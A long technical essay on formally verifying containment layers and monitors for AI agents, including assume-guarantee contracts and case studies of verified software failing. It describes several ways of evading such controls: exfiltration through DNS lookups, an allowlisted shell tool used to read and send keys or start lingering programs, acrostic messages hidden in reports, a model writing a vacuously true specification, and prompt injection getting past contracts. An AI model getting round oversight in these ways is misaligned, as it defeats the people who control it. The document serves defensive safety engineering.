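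Larger systems have more channels to cover. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes agents that click on screens, call web services and use tools. Each new channel needs one piece of code to intercept actions and another to translate them into a common format before a shared policy can apply. If the engineers forget a channel, actions taken through it never reach the policy.

Controlling who holds the passwords and keys can bring a layer closer to exclusivity. *Proof of Execution* (2026) assumes that its log contains every effect, which it calls its strongest assumption about deployment. It derives this assumption from a rule that only the component carrying out approved actions may hold credentials, so an agent that gets around the layer can't log in to anything. The rule works well for a bank account or a database, but it wouldn't stop an agent from sending data out through DNS lookups, as in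 the OpenAI incident, because a lookup doesn't need a password.

The PocketFlow paper argues that its guarantee doesn't weaken as AI gets more capable, because the guarantee's conditions concern ordinary deterministic code. That is true of the theorem, but less clearly of its assumptions. A more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in the operating system, and exploiting it would break effect exclusivity. After the Hugging Face break-in, a safety case can't treat this as a remote possibility. The paper does recommend combining the proof with sandboxing and isolation.

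### Conditions that constrain nothing

The paper's most useful finding is the pipeline's failure on the document workflow. The pipeline works from a template with fields for file reads and tool calls. The workflow's sensitive action read documents and added each one to a list called `docs_read`, and a second list specified which documents it was allowed to read. The template had no field for either list.

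With the information barrier in place, the AI model recorded document reads as tool calls. The condition "every tool call is on the allowlist" therefore meant that every document the agent read was on its list of permitted documents. A reviewer would need to know that "tool calls" meant document reads, but the condition did restrict the agent.

Without the barrier, the AI model had access to the code, where reading a document didn't count as a tool call. It used this to write a specification in which the list of tool calls always stayed empty. "Every tool call is on the allowlist" was still true, but only because there were no tool calls to check. The specification passed all three quality checks and Dafny accepted the proof, even though nothing in the proof limited which documents the agent could read.

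A condition is vacuous if it holds only because it never has anything to apply to. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits the idea to Beer and colleagues, who in 2001 published an efficient way to detect such cases when checking a formula against a model. The quality checks missed this case because they damage the invariant and the proofs and then confirm that verification fails. Those parts of the specification were sound, and no check tested whether each safety condition ever applied to anything.

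The researchers propose requiring that, for every safety condition, the system can reach a state in which the relevant list isn't empty. Some tools already do something similar. Kani, a verifier for Rust, checks whether each annotation is reachable. *KaPilot* (2026) explains that this exposes a precondition that is always false, which would otherwise let any code pass.

This kind of automatic check will also raise false alarms. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that engineers don't consider every vacuous condition a problem. In the faulty PocketFlow specification, the condition on file reads was also vacuous, but this was harmless because the workflow had no node that read files. A check would flag both conditions, and a person would have to work out that only one of them left a gap.

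Automatically generated specifications are often empty or nearly so. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 specifications that older tools and language models had produced and a verifier had accepted. It classed 25.7 per cent of them as empty. For one tool, 90.7 per cent of the accepted specifications with a postcondition had a precondition that ruled out every valid input.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method in which a language model writes Dafny code. On a standard set of simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the samples, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted samples had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether it gives the right answer. The earlier method never asked for postconditions, so the mistake is to treat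 the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested a quick automatic check, which requires at least one postcondition to refer to something defined in a separate specification. They warn that the check can reject meaningful specifications and accept empty ones. In their system, every component passes the check by construction, yet 11 to 15 per cent of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

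Another approach is to translate the specification back into ordinary language. *claimcheck* (2026) has one AI model describe a formal specification in English without seeing the original requirement, so that the description can't repeat what the author meant. This should help with many errors, but it might not help with PocketFlow's empty condition, because "every tool call is on the allowlist" sounds reasonable in English. To find the problem, someone has to notice that the list of tool calls never grows.

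An easy precaution for a safety case is to ask for two example runs per condition: one in which the agent does something permitted and the relevant record grows, and one in which it attempts something forbidden and the layer blocks it. The faulty PocketFlow specification would have failed on the first run.

### Why a shell command empties the guarantee

The strength of the theorem depends on how much a single action can do. PocketFlow's condition on tools checks only which tool the agent calls. That is fine for a calculator, but if a developer adds a `shell` tool to the allowlist, which runs any line of text as a command on the computer, the condition allows the agent to call it with any command.

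The AI can then ask the shell to print `/home/keys.txt`. The layer finds `shell` on the allowlist and runs the command. It treats this as a tool call, not a file read, so it doesn't apply the workspace condition. The AI can use the shell in the same way to send the keys to an outside server or start a program that keeps running after the step limit. Every step satisfies the policy and the theorem is still true, but the theorem no longer rules out anything the developer was worried about.

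The developer could try to restrict the text of the commands. A rule that allows only five exact commands works, because it turns the shell back into five narrow actions. A rule meant to recognise dangerous commands is much less effective. For example, the effect of the harmless-looking command `python report.py` depends on what is in the file, which the agent may have just written.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires an agent to supply a proof with every tool call, showing that every possible outcome would preserve a stated constraint. Calls without a proof don't run. This is stronger than checking the tool's name against a list, but it relies on a model of what the tool can do, and an accurate model of a shell would have to allow almost any outcome.

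This is a serious limit because coding agents do much of their work through a shell. Their developers can still use a proof, but they have to move the boundary outward by running the shell inside an isolated virtual machine and verifying the layer that controls what leaves that machine. The layer then controls actions such as "open a connection to this address", and the agent can run anything inside the machine.

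### Boundary properties and properties of meaning

Containment verification works for boundary-enforceable properties, which an engineer can state in terms of typed actions, their arguments, the events at the boundary and the system's state. Examples that matter for advanced AI include preventing unauthorised payments or changes to the software that monitors the agent.

Boundary properties can depend on what an agent has already done. *Tether* (2026) lets users write policies that track the agent's past actions, and tries to prove in Lean that no run, however long, can reach a forbidden state. One example query checks whether data marked secret can ever reach the text that the agent works from. This requires tracking which data is marked secret, but not interpreting its contents.

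The method does not cover truthfulness or manipulation. The typed interface is designed to discard meaning, so the proof does not depend on how the AI works.

A proof can show that an agent sends messages only to its supervisor, but the first letters of the sentences in a permitted report could still spell out a password. The password would leak if the supervisor passed the report on.

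## Linking a proven component to claims about its environment

The PocketFlow theorem depends on several facts about what lies outside the verified loop, for example that every effect goes through the loop and that the parser delivers well-formed actions. A safety case needs separate evidence for each of them. Engineers record these facts as assumptions in an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component needs from its environment and what it guarantees if those needs are met. The environment is everything else that affects the component, including other software, the hardware and the AI model.

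*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) describes verification theorems about AI agents as showing that an agent's behaviour satisfies certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. A verified agent can therefore violate its requirements if an assumption is false.

### What a contract means

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*). The assumption *A* and the guarantee *G* are both sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of what happens at the component's boundary. A component *M* satisfies the contract if every behaviour it can produce is either in *G* or outside *A*:

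*M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*

For the water-tank controller, *A* contains the behaviours in which the level rises by at most 2 centimetres a second and the valve closes within three seconds. *G* contains those in which the level never passes 100 centimetres. If a pipe bursts and the level rises by 10 centimetres a second, the controller satisfies its contract even if the tank overflows.

Any component satisfies a contract whose assumption can never be true. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) calls a contract "incompatible" if no environment can meet its assumption, and "inconsistent" if no component can satisfy it. Reviewers should check for incompatible contracts early, because a proof that a component satisfies one is vacuous, like PocketFlow's condition on tool calls that never happened.

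Authors also have to distinguish assumptions from triggers. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. A request for a refund is a trigger, so it belongs inside the guarantee. The distinction is especially important for a containment layer because the AI model is part of the layer's environment. If "the model requests only permitted actions" were an assumption, a layer that blocked nothing would satisfy the contract.

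A contract refines another if it has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. *Pacti* (2023), which describes a tool for analysing contracts, gives the exact conditions for (*A*, *G*) to refine (*A′*, *G′*):

*A′* ⊆ *A* and *G* ∪ ¬*A* ⊆ *G′* ∪ ¬*A′*

A tank controller that handles a rise of 3 centimetres a second and keeps the level below 95 satisfies a refinement of the original contract, so engineers can install it without changing the rest of the safety case. If a new network filter blocks more attacks but works only when another program has already looked up each address, its contract is not a refinement, because the safety case now needs evidence about the other program.

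Contracts also compose. If each guarantee is written in its full form, *G* ∪ ¬*A*, two components together guarantee *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂. Their joint assumption is (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂), so the environment has to meet only the assumptions that the components don't meet for each other. For example, the containment layer assumes that traffic from the agent's machine can go only to the layer. A hypervisor can guarantee this if engineers have loaded the reviewed configuration. The pair then depends on that configuration being loaded and on the two components' remaining assumptions.

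Composition can go wrong when one component changes something while another is acting. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires a check that each component's proof allows for such changes. For example, a merchant may charge for an earlier purchase while an agent is booking a hotel, so the proof about payments has to allow for late charges.

### Circular assumptions

The simplest way to combine proofs about two components is to prove that one guarantees *A* unconditionally and that the other guarantees a property *P* whenever *A* holds. Together they guarantee *P*. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains that this rule is sound, meaning it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The rule is also complete, because *A* can always be a full description of the unconditional component. It saves effort only if *A* is much simpler than that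 full description.

Components often depend on each other, which makes the reasoning harder. As Abadi and Lamport explain in *Composing Specifications* (1993), a component has to work properly only while its environment does, which includes the other components.

Suppose a checker program compares the containment layer's code with the verified version before every action, and stops the system if they differ. The layer refuses any action that would alter the checker. This gives two contracts: "if the checker is always genuine, the layer is always genuine" and "if the layer is always genuine, the checker is always genuine". Together, these contracts do not prove that both programs are always genuine. If someone installs altered copies of both at the start, both contracts are still satisfied because their assumptions are false.

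Two further conditions make the reasoning sound:

1. Both programs are genuine at the start, and the evidence for this relies on neither of them.
2. Each guarantee holds at least one step longer than the assumption it depends on.

The proof uses induction over alternating checks and actions. If the layer is genuine during one action, it does not alter the checker. The checker is therefore still genuine when it inspects the layer before the next action, so only a genuine layer can carry out that action.

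Abadi and Lamport adopted the second condition after finding a flaw in their earlier method. They had written specifications as "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) they point out that this form lets a component violate its guarantee first, as long as the environment violates the assumption later. The condition also affects how engineers build the system. If the checker ran only once a minute, an altered layer would have time to alter the checker before the next inspection.

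Induction over time works for safety properties, which can only fail at some definite step, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen. For example, two services that each guarantee to shut down eventually if the other does could both wait forever without violating either contract. Adding a deadline solves this, because a service that misses a deadline does so at a definite time. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which concerns software that chooses routes through a network, puts time into the assumptions to keep circular reasoning sound.

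People can also reason in a circle in the informal parts of a safety case. A network reviewer might accept a loose firewall rule because the containment layer blocks bad addresses, while the layer's proof assumes that the firewall is strict. Drawing an arrow from each claim to the claims it relies on makes such loops easier to find.

### The sandbox claim as contracts

In the sandbox example, the layer's guarantee is subclaim 1: the layer refuses every action outside the policy. Each assumption of the proof becomes a residual claim that someone has to support by other means:

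| Assumption of the proof | Claim in the safety case | Support | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every outside effect goes through the layer | The agent's machine has one network route, which leads to the layer | Configuration review; monitoring of traffic outside the machine | Channels that nobody listed |
| The parser delivers only listed action types | Malformed model output never reaches the layer as an action | Tests with random and hostile text | Inputs that nobody tried |
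| The running code is the verified code | The installed file matches the verified build | Automatic comparison at every start | Changes made while the program runs |
| The layer handles one action at a time and keeps its records | Restarts and simultaneous requests don't reset or corrupt the counters | Restart and load tests | Rare timing faults |

Combining verified components can replace some claims about the environment with narrower ones. With a verified hypervisor, the claim about the network route becomes a claim about a configuration file and the hardware. This helps because an engineer can quickly compare the file with its reviewed version. But the argument always depends on some claims that no component guarantees.

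The table covers only what the layer needs to enforce its policy. For that enforcement to provide real safety, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires two further conditions, which it calls fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity means that the software's records continue to match reality. Fidelity would fail if the layer correctly recorded that it sent a query to an approved search tool, but the tool's operator passed every query on to another company.

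Adequacy means that the world is safe whenever the records comply with the rules. Engineers can sometimes prove this. For example, if recorded spending is never less than real spending, and the rules keep recorded spending within a budget, then real spending is within the budget too. Engineers still have to decide whether the rules cover everything they care about. A travel contract could require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match.

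### An inspection rover

Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues did this kind of linking for a whole system in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*. They designed the navigation software for a rover that explores an indoor grid, visits unusually hot locations, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. The rover was a research example and they did not build the full system, so they describe their safety case as an interim version.

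They identified 25 hazards and wrote 28 formal requirements, including three for the whole system: the rover never runs out of battery, never hits an obstacle, and visits every hot location it can reach. Each tool had a different job:

- **FRET** turned requirements in restricted English into logical formulas. It proved nothing about the rover, but writing the requirements for it exposed many questions about what the original sentences meant.
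- **CoCoSim**, with a model checker called Kind 2, tried to derive the requirements for the whole system from the components' contracts. It proved the battery requirement in under 20 seconds. It proved the requirement about hot locations only for small grids, taking minutes for a 3 × 3 grid and hours for a 4 × 4 one. Larger grids timed out.
- **Kind 2** also checked a simple implementation of the component that chooses the next destination. It proved most of that component's requirements in under a second, but at least one only for grids up to 4 × 4.
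- **Event-B** proved that the planner's routes never include a known obstacle. It uses logical proof and doesn't enumerate states, so the size of the grid was not a problem.
- **AdvoCATE** held the safety case and connected the results to the hazards.

The researchers did not formally verify that the rover never hits an obstacle, because they had no CoCoSim model of the vision system. The planner avoids only the obstacles it receives as input, so the safety case still needs evidence that the vision system detects every obstacle. It also needs evidence that the rover determines its position correctly, which the researchers left to physical testing.

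Even the battery requirement needed more than a proof. The argument for it has four parts: the formula expresses the English requirement, CoCoSim's results are trustworthy, the models in the different tools describe the same design, and the verification result is valid. People had to review the formula by hand, as well as the consistency between models wherever they had no automatic check. Bourbouh and colleagues say that combining the results took intensive cooperation between safety and verification experts, much of it ad hoc.

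The study shows that engineers can turn some assumptions into checks. After the hazard analysis, the researchers added a component that confirms that the starting position, the charger, the obstacles and the hot locations are in different places. It also compares the starting position reported by the vision system with the predefined one.

### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

The rover's designers had no model of the vision system, so they couldn't say exactly how accurate it had to be. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, worked out the required accuracy for an experimental system that steers aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from a camera image. A conventional controller uses these estimates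 to turn left, turn right or go straight. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

The researchers divided position and heading into three bands each, which gives nine possible estimates. They first confirmed that the controller is safe if every estimate is correct. Then they removed the network and let an algorithm work out what any replacement would have to do:

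1. Let the estimates take any values at all, and mark every state in which the plane has left the taxiway or turned too far.
2. Work backwards, marking every state that leads to a marked one before another estimate can prevent it.
3. Group together the states that are indistinguishable from the estimates so far, and mark the whole group if any member is marked.
4. Delete everything marked. The remaining sequences of estimates are the safe ones.

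The result is the weakest assumption. It rules out exactly the sequences of estimates that could lead to a violation, so any network that satisfies it makes the modelled system safe.

Suppose the plane starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right. The plane is now in the right-hand band and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the heading limit, so the next estimate must be one of the three that make the controller turn left. One of these, "in the centre, pointing right", is wrong about the position but harmless. The assumption is more lenient than requiring accurate estimates, because it rules out only errors that would take the plane off the taxiway or past the heading limit.

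The assumption is also small, with seven states compared with 99 in the model of the controller and plane. The algorithm found it in less than a tenth of a second. With 101 position bands, the model grew to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

But proving that TaxiNet meets the assumption would require a mathematical model of the network, the camera and every condition of light and weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible and use the assumption as a run-time monitor instead.

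### Monitoring an assumption at run time

The TaxiNet monitor compares each new estimate with the safe sequences and aborts if the estimate doesn't fit. The plane's true position isn't available to the monitor, so the researchers derived its rule from the estimates alone. A separate analysis confirmed that the model with this monitor never violates either safety property.

The drawback is that the monitor eventually stops the plane. The researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and calculated that the chance of an abort approached 100 per cent as the journey got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. In the error rates they list, the network recognises the centre band 96 per cent of the time, the right-hand band 60 per cent and the left-hand band only 32 per cent. A safety case would also have to show that aborting is safe, for instance that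 a plane can stop on the taxiway without another one hitting it.

How often the system aborts also depends on conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports TaxiNet's results in bright and dark conditions. For one combination of position and heading, correct estimates fell from 964 in the bright to 499 in the dark, while one incorrect estimate rose from 44 cases to 621. The monitor's guarantee covers both conditions because it allows for any error, but an abort rate calculated from bright images could be far too low in the dark.

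The monitor also relies on the model of how the plane moves. If the camera froze on a picture of a centred plane, the controller would keep steering straight and the monitor would never flag a problem. In the model this is safe, because a plane that starts in the centre and goes straight stays in the centre. On a real taxiway, a crosswind could push the plane onto the grass.

Xiao and colleagues' tool, ContrAgent, monitors AI agents at run time. It keeps separate verdicts for the environment and the agent, so an operator can tell whether a service supplied bad data or the agent broke a rule. Logically, the agent has satisfied its contract once the assumption about the environment fails, but ContrAgent still blocks the event, which is the sensible choice for a safety system.

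In a test on customer-service tasks, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked from 32 to 98 per cent, while success on permitted tasks fell only from 91 to 90 per cent. Putting the rules in the agent's prompt blocked 94 per cent of forbidden tasks, but success on permitted tasks fell to 64 per cent. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, which made the software underlying the tool. These figures measure how well contracts restrain an agent, not how reliably a monitor detects a false assumption. The researchers describe their contracts as a first step towards composition and refinement for agents.

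ContrAgent's failures show what a monitor at the boundary can miss. The researchers replayed recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in emails and other data. Contracts written without knowledge of them reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. Of the attacks that got through, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call, and some worked through the agent's written reply. The rest used tool calls with legitimate values.

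Monitors can also act too late. ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool has already done. OpenAI's monitoring detected the DNS breach only after the requests had left. Monitoring an assumption, like the simplex arrangement, helps only when there is time to intervene, so a safety case also needs measures that prevent data from leaving through an unlisted channel.

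### Can an informal claim support a formal assumption?

A sceptic can object that none of this formally links the component to its environment. The rule for combining components requires a proof that the environment meets the assumption, but "the network is configured as described" is an informal statement that a reviewer has approved, and further review cannot prove it formally.

This is correct, so nobody should describe the top claim of such a safety case as proved. But safety cases rest partly on judgement anyway, and the practical question is whether people gather better evidence for an assumption once they have written it down.

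Contracts probably make many assumptions about a component's environment testable. "Configured as described" is too vague to test, but the author of a contract has to write something like "the agent's machine has exactly one network route, and it cannot look up outside names". A script can test both conditions before every run. The second would have been a useful check against the DNS fault at OpenAI, if someone had thought to write it.

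A safety case can also assign responsibility for an assumption. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes labelling each premise of a safety case as proved, assigned to a responsible party, mitigated by measures such as testing, or accepted as a risk. If a payment provider changes its access rules, the other parties can then trace which proofs relied on the old ones. The paper's labels are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the scheme on a deployed system. The paper also warns that an agreement to answer for a failure "does not replace the evidence" that the service works.

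The reply is weakest for claims of completeness, such as "there is no other channel". Writing such a claim down doesn't let testers confirm it, because they can only search for counterexamples. A precise assumption can also fail. The TaxiNet assumption is exact, a program can check it against any recorded journey, and the network's developers are its obvious owners, but the calculations show that the network will almost certainly violate it on a long enough journey.

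## How formally proven components have failed

The best evidence on how proven components fail comes from searches for bugs in software that others had verified. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The hard part of such a system is its protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent. All three prototypes come with machine-checked proofs that the code implements its protocol correctly.

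The researchers read the code and specifications, subjected the systems to network faults and disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the unproven code that connects the proven core to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. (The paper's text mentions four tool bugs, but its table lists three, which fits the total.) They found no bugs in the protocols, although they looked for them specifically and spent more than eight months on the search.

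These bugs and the other cases below had five kinds of cause: a wrong or incomplete specification, a false assumption about the environment, unproven code around the proven core, a fault in a proof tool or compiler, and a physical effect outside the model. These categories overlap a little. If a system mishandles lost messages, for example, one engineer might blame the unproven shim code and another the assumption that no message gets lost.

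### Wrong or incomplete specifications

WPA2, the standard that has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s, starts each connection with a four-message handshake that sets up an encryption key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described an attack that let outsiders decrypt traffic from many devices. Every device they tested was vulnerable to some version of it.

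The attack doesn't reveal the key or impersonate anyone, so both proved properties are still true. But when the third message of the handshake arrived twice, many devices installed the same key again and restarted the counter that numbers their packets. The encryption method's own security proof assumed that no packet number is used twice with the same key, and the model of the handshake didn't cover when a device should install the key. Writing the two proofs as contracts would have shown that neither component guaranteed what the encryption assumed.

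Fonseca and colleagues found a similar omission in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code recognises and ignores the copy, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they define the property they proved more narrowly than the researchers do. Their position is reasonable, but someone who relied on the proof without knowing their definition could have built an application that failed.

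Other specifications are wrong. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in the partly verified cryptographic library libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, both from Cryspen (which the paper calls CE Labs). Four were in specifications and proofs, and the other nine were in unverified code.

One of the four concerns ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. A step called decompression scales a *d*-bit number *y* up to the range 0 to 3328 and rounds the result:

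decompress(*y*) = ⌊(3329·*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋

Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The formal specification added 1664 instead, which is the right number for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3329. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 1664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, claims that the two formulas disagree on every input. This is true for the shorter lengths it lists, but the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible 11-bit inputs.

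The running code used the correct formula, so this error didn't put users at risk. But nobody can prove that correct code matches a wrong specification, so completing the proof should have exposed the error. It had been in the file since August 2024, which raises the question of why nobody found it sooner.

A more worrying case is when the code and the specification are wrong in the same way. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, also worked on HACL\*, an older verified library. Bhargavan (2026) recalls in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that HACL\*'s developers twice found errors in its specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. This suggests that incorrect code had passed verification.

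### False assumptions about the environment

Chapar's protocol assumes that the network delivers every message exactly once, but its servers sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from everyone using the receiving server. A duplicate could overwrite new data with old. In one test, this caused a client to see the reply to a request but not the request. When Fonseca and colleagues reported these bugs, the developers answered that the guarantee holds if the communication assumptions hold. That is true, but the system they had built didn't meet those assumptions.

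Proofs about programs often assume unlimited memory too. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server crashed because it ran out of stack memory while preparing the missing entries. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug, but the function that crashed was generated from proven code. The proof was sound for a model with no memory limit, much as the proof of the 300-message limit was sound for a counter that could grow forever.

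An assumption about the processor can also be false. For speed, libcrux uses instructions that process several numbers at once, and its proofs rely on axioms, which are unproved statements about what those instructions do. Symbolic Software (2026) reported in February that the specification of one multiplication was wrong, which made some of the axioms false. A proof that uses a false axiom can't be trusted until someone repairs it, and if the axiom contradicts another one, an engineer can prove any statement, even a false one.

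### Unproven code around the proven core

Most of the known bugs are in this group. Verdi's snapshot code deleted the old snapshot of its data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't mark the ones inside a user's data, so the server could read one request as several. The second bug is particularly relevant to containment layers like PocketFlow's, because a parser with the same fault might turn one permitted action into several unintended ones.

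Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. None of the 11 was in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. For instance, wrong assumptions about packet size caused two of Verdi's bugs, while IronFleet's developers had proved that every message fits into a network packet.

The faulty part of a formally verified library can be a small fraction of its code. HACL\* includes 135,000 lines of C and assembly that its tools generate from verified source, and 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different platforms. According to Bhargavan, users found bugs in those 1,800 lines more often than the developers found errors in the specifications.

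In a similar bug in libcrux, a backup routine for one processor instruction got the order of bytes wrong. Kobeissi reports that this caused decryption failures in the Signal messenger's new quantum-resistant encryption. Bhargavan acknowledges that he introduced the bug, in code that never ran on the modern Arm machines he used for testing. Lutra Security's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-76234* (August 2026) lists another group of libcrux bugs, including a crash and faulty checks on secret keys, with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

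hpke-rs numbered encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter. Symbolic Software reports that the counter silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library would reuse numbers that the encryption requires to be unique. The attack on WPA2 had exploited the same kind of reuse nine years earlier.

### Proof tools and compilers

IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, ran the Dafny verifier on each file and read its output. If the prover inside Dafny crashed, Dafny printed a normal summary with no errors, followed by a message about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary and reported that the file had passed, even if the program contained a false assertion. This could easily happen in practice, because the downloadable version of IronFleet included a prover that crashed every time it started. Fonseca and colleagues found no fault in the parts of the tools that reason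 about proofs.

The libcrux proofs had a comparable weakness. One lemma (an intermediate theorem) falsely stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, fit into a single bit. A working prover would have rejected it, but Symbolic Software found that the build skipped proofs in modules labelled "slow" by default, and that no automated run in the repository changed this setting. The module with the false lemma was on the slow list, yet Cryspen's documentation listed it as fully verified. The build also skipped the proofs that would have exposed the wrong decompression formula.

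Kobeissi's criticism led to a bitter dispute. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) had contrasted the first few bugs with Cryspen's advertised promise of "the highest level of assurance". Bhargavan replied on 12 February that verification applies only to the verified modules, that libcrux was still a pre-release library, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software responded by citing the false lemma and the two specification errors in ML-KEM.

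Bhargavan's claim is defensible if "code" means only the code that runs. But he also wrote that developers must reverify all the code before accepting any change, which is hard to reconcile with the build settings. Kobeissi isn't neutral, since Cryspen had blocked his firm's account and the firm sells security services, but he quotes the settings from a public repository where anyone can check them. Bhargavan also promised clearer documentation. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly favours Kobeissi, reports that Bhargavan later told The Register "we did not do great with these advisories", meaning the public warnings about the bugs.

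Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library as in Cryspen's. However, he reports that the two projects differ in how systematically they document the verified parts and run the proofs.

A tool translates libcrux's Rust code into the prover's language before anything is proved about it. Symbolic Software (2026) counted 35 steps in this translation, none of them verified. If one step changed what the program does, the proof would apply to a different program from the one people run.

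Compilers create a similar risk after the proof. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published results from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Fonseca and colleagues report that this testing found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof.

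Six of the bugs that Yang's team found in the CompCert compiler made it produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Another problem was that CompCert produced invalid instructions because its model of a processor's instructions was incomplete, though a tool that ran after the compiler caught them. The team also found bugs in the optimisation stages of other compilers, but none in the corresponding proven parts of CompCert. They used about six years of processor time trying to make the latest version available to them produce wrong code, and failed. By then, CompCert's developer had extended the proof to part of the front end, partly because of the team's reports.

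### Physical effects outside the model

The isolation proofs for the seL4 kernel leave out timing channels. In *The Last Mile* (2014), David Cock and colleagues studied two such channels on seL4, using 2,000 hours of observations. In one of them, a program learns about another from the state of the cache, a fast memory that both use. The defences they tested worked well on older processors but were weaker on newer ones, which also had new channels. The same kernel, with the same proof, could therefore protect secrets less well on a newer chip.

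In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory, even if the kernel had no bugs. The seL4 kernel's proofs assume that the processor enforces memory permissions, so they did not rule out the attack, and seL4's developers had to add a workaround for the affected chips. Running a dangerous agent on a separate machine may be safer than relying on a proven kernel to isolate it from other programs on a shared one.

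Cryptographers try to avoid timing leaks by writing "constant-time" code, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. Bhargavan warns that compilers sometimes undo this property and that Cryspen doesn't prove that the compiled library has it. In July 2026 RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust software, listed a timing leak in a libcrux package. Even a complete proof that the package computes the right answers wouldn't have ruled out the leak, because the package would give the same answers with or without it.

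Some newer proofs do cover timing. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by language models, has proofs that its assembly code is constant-time under models of six instruction sets. Because the proofs apply to the assembly code, the compiler can't introduce timing leaks, but a real processor may still behave differently from its model.

### Do failures move to the unproven parts?

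Most of the evidence fits the view that the bugs found around proven code were always there and are now the only ones left to find. This is a simpler explanation than proofs pushing failures out of the proven code and into whatever surrounds it. Unverified systems evidently have the same kinds of faults, with no proof to displace them. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use. Of 555 bugs, 46 involved communication, crash recovery, or logs and snapshots, which are the same jobs that Verdi's and Chapar's shims got wrong.

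Only 12 of the 555 reported bugs were in protocols, so proving the protocols correct would have prevented about 2 per cent of the total. This supports the view that most of the risk comes from residual claims, at least for systems like these, though a protocol bug may do more harm than a typical one.

Some of the failures, however, are possible only when there is a proof. These include errors in the formal specification, false lemmas and faults in NuBuild. They usually do no damage on their own because, as Fonseca and colleagues point out, a proved property fails only if the code has a bug and the specification or tools have a matching one that hides it. But they matter a great deal to a safety case, because the reviewer is giving credit for a proof that may not exist.

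An attacker can also change where failures occur by choosing where to look. Rushby (2009) notes in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that penetration testers deliberately target the assumptions behind proofs because these are the most attractive points of attack. A capable misaligned agent might do the same. A reviewer can't use bug counts from random tests and volunteers' reports to determine how long the unproven parts would withstand such an agent.

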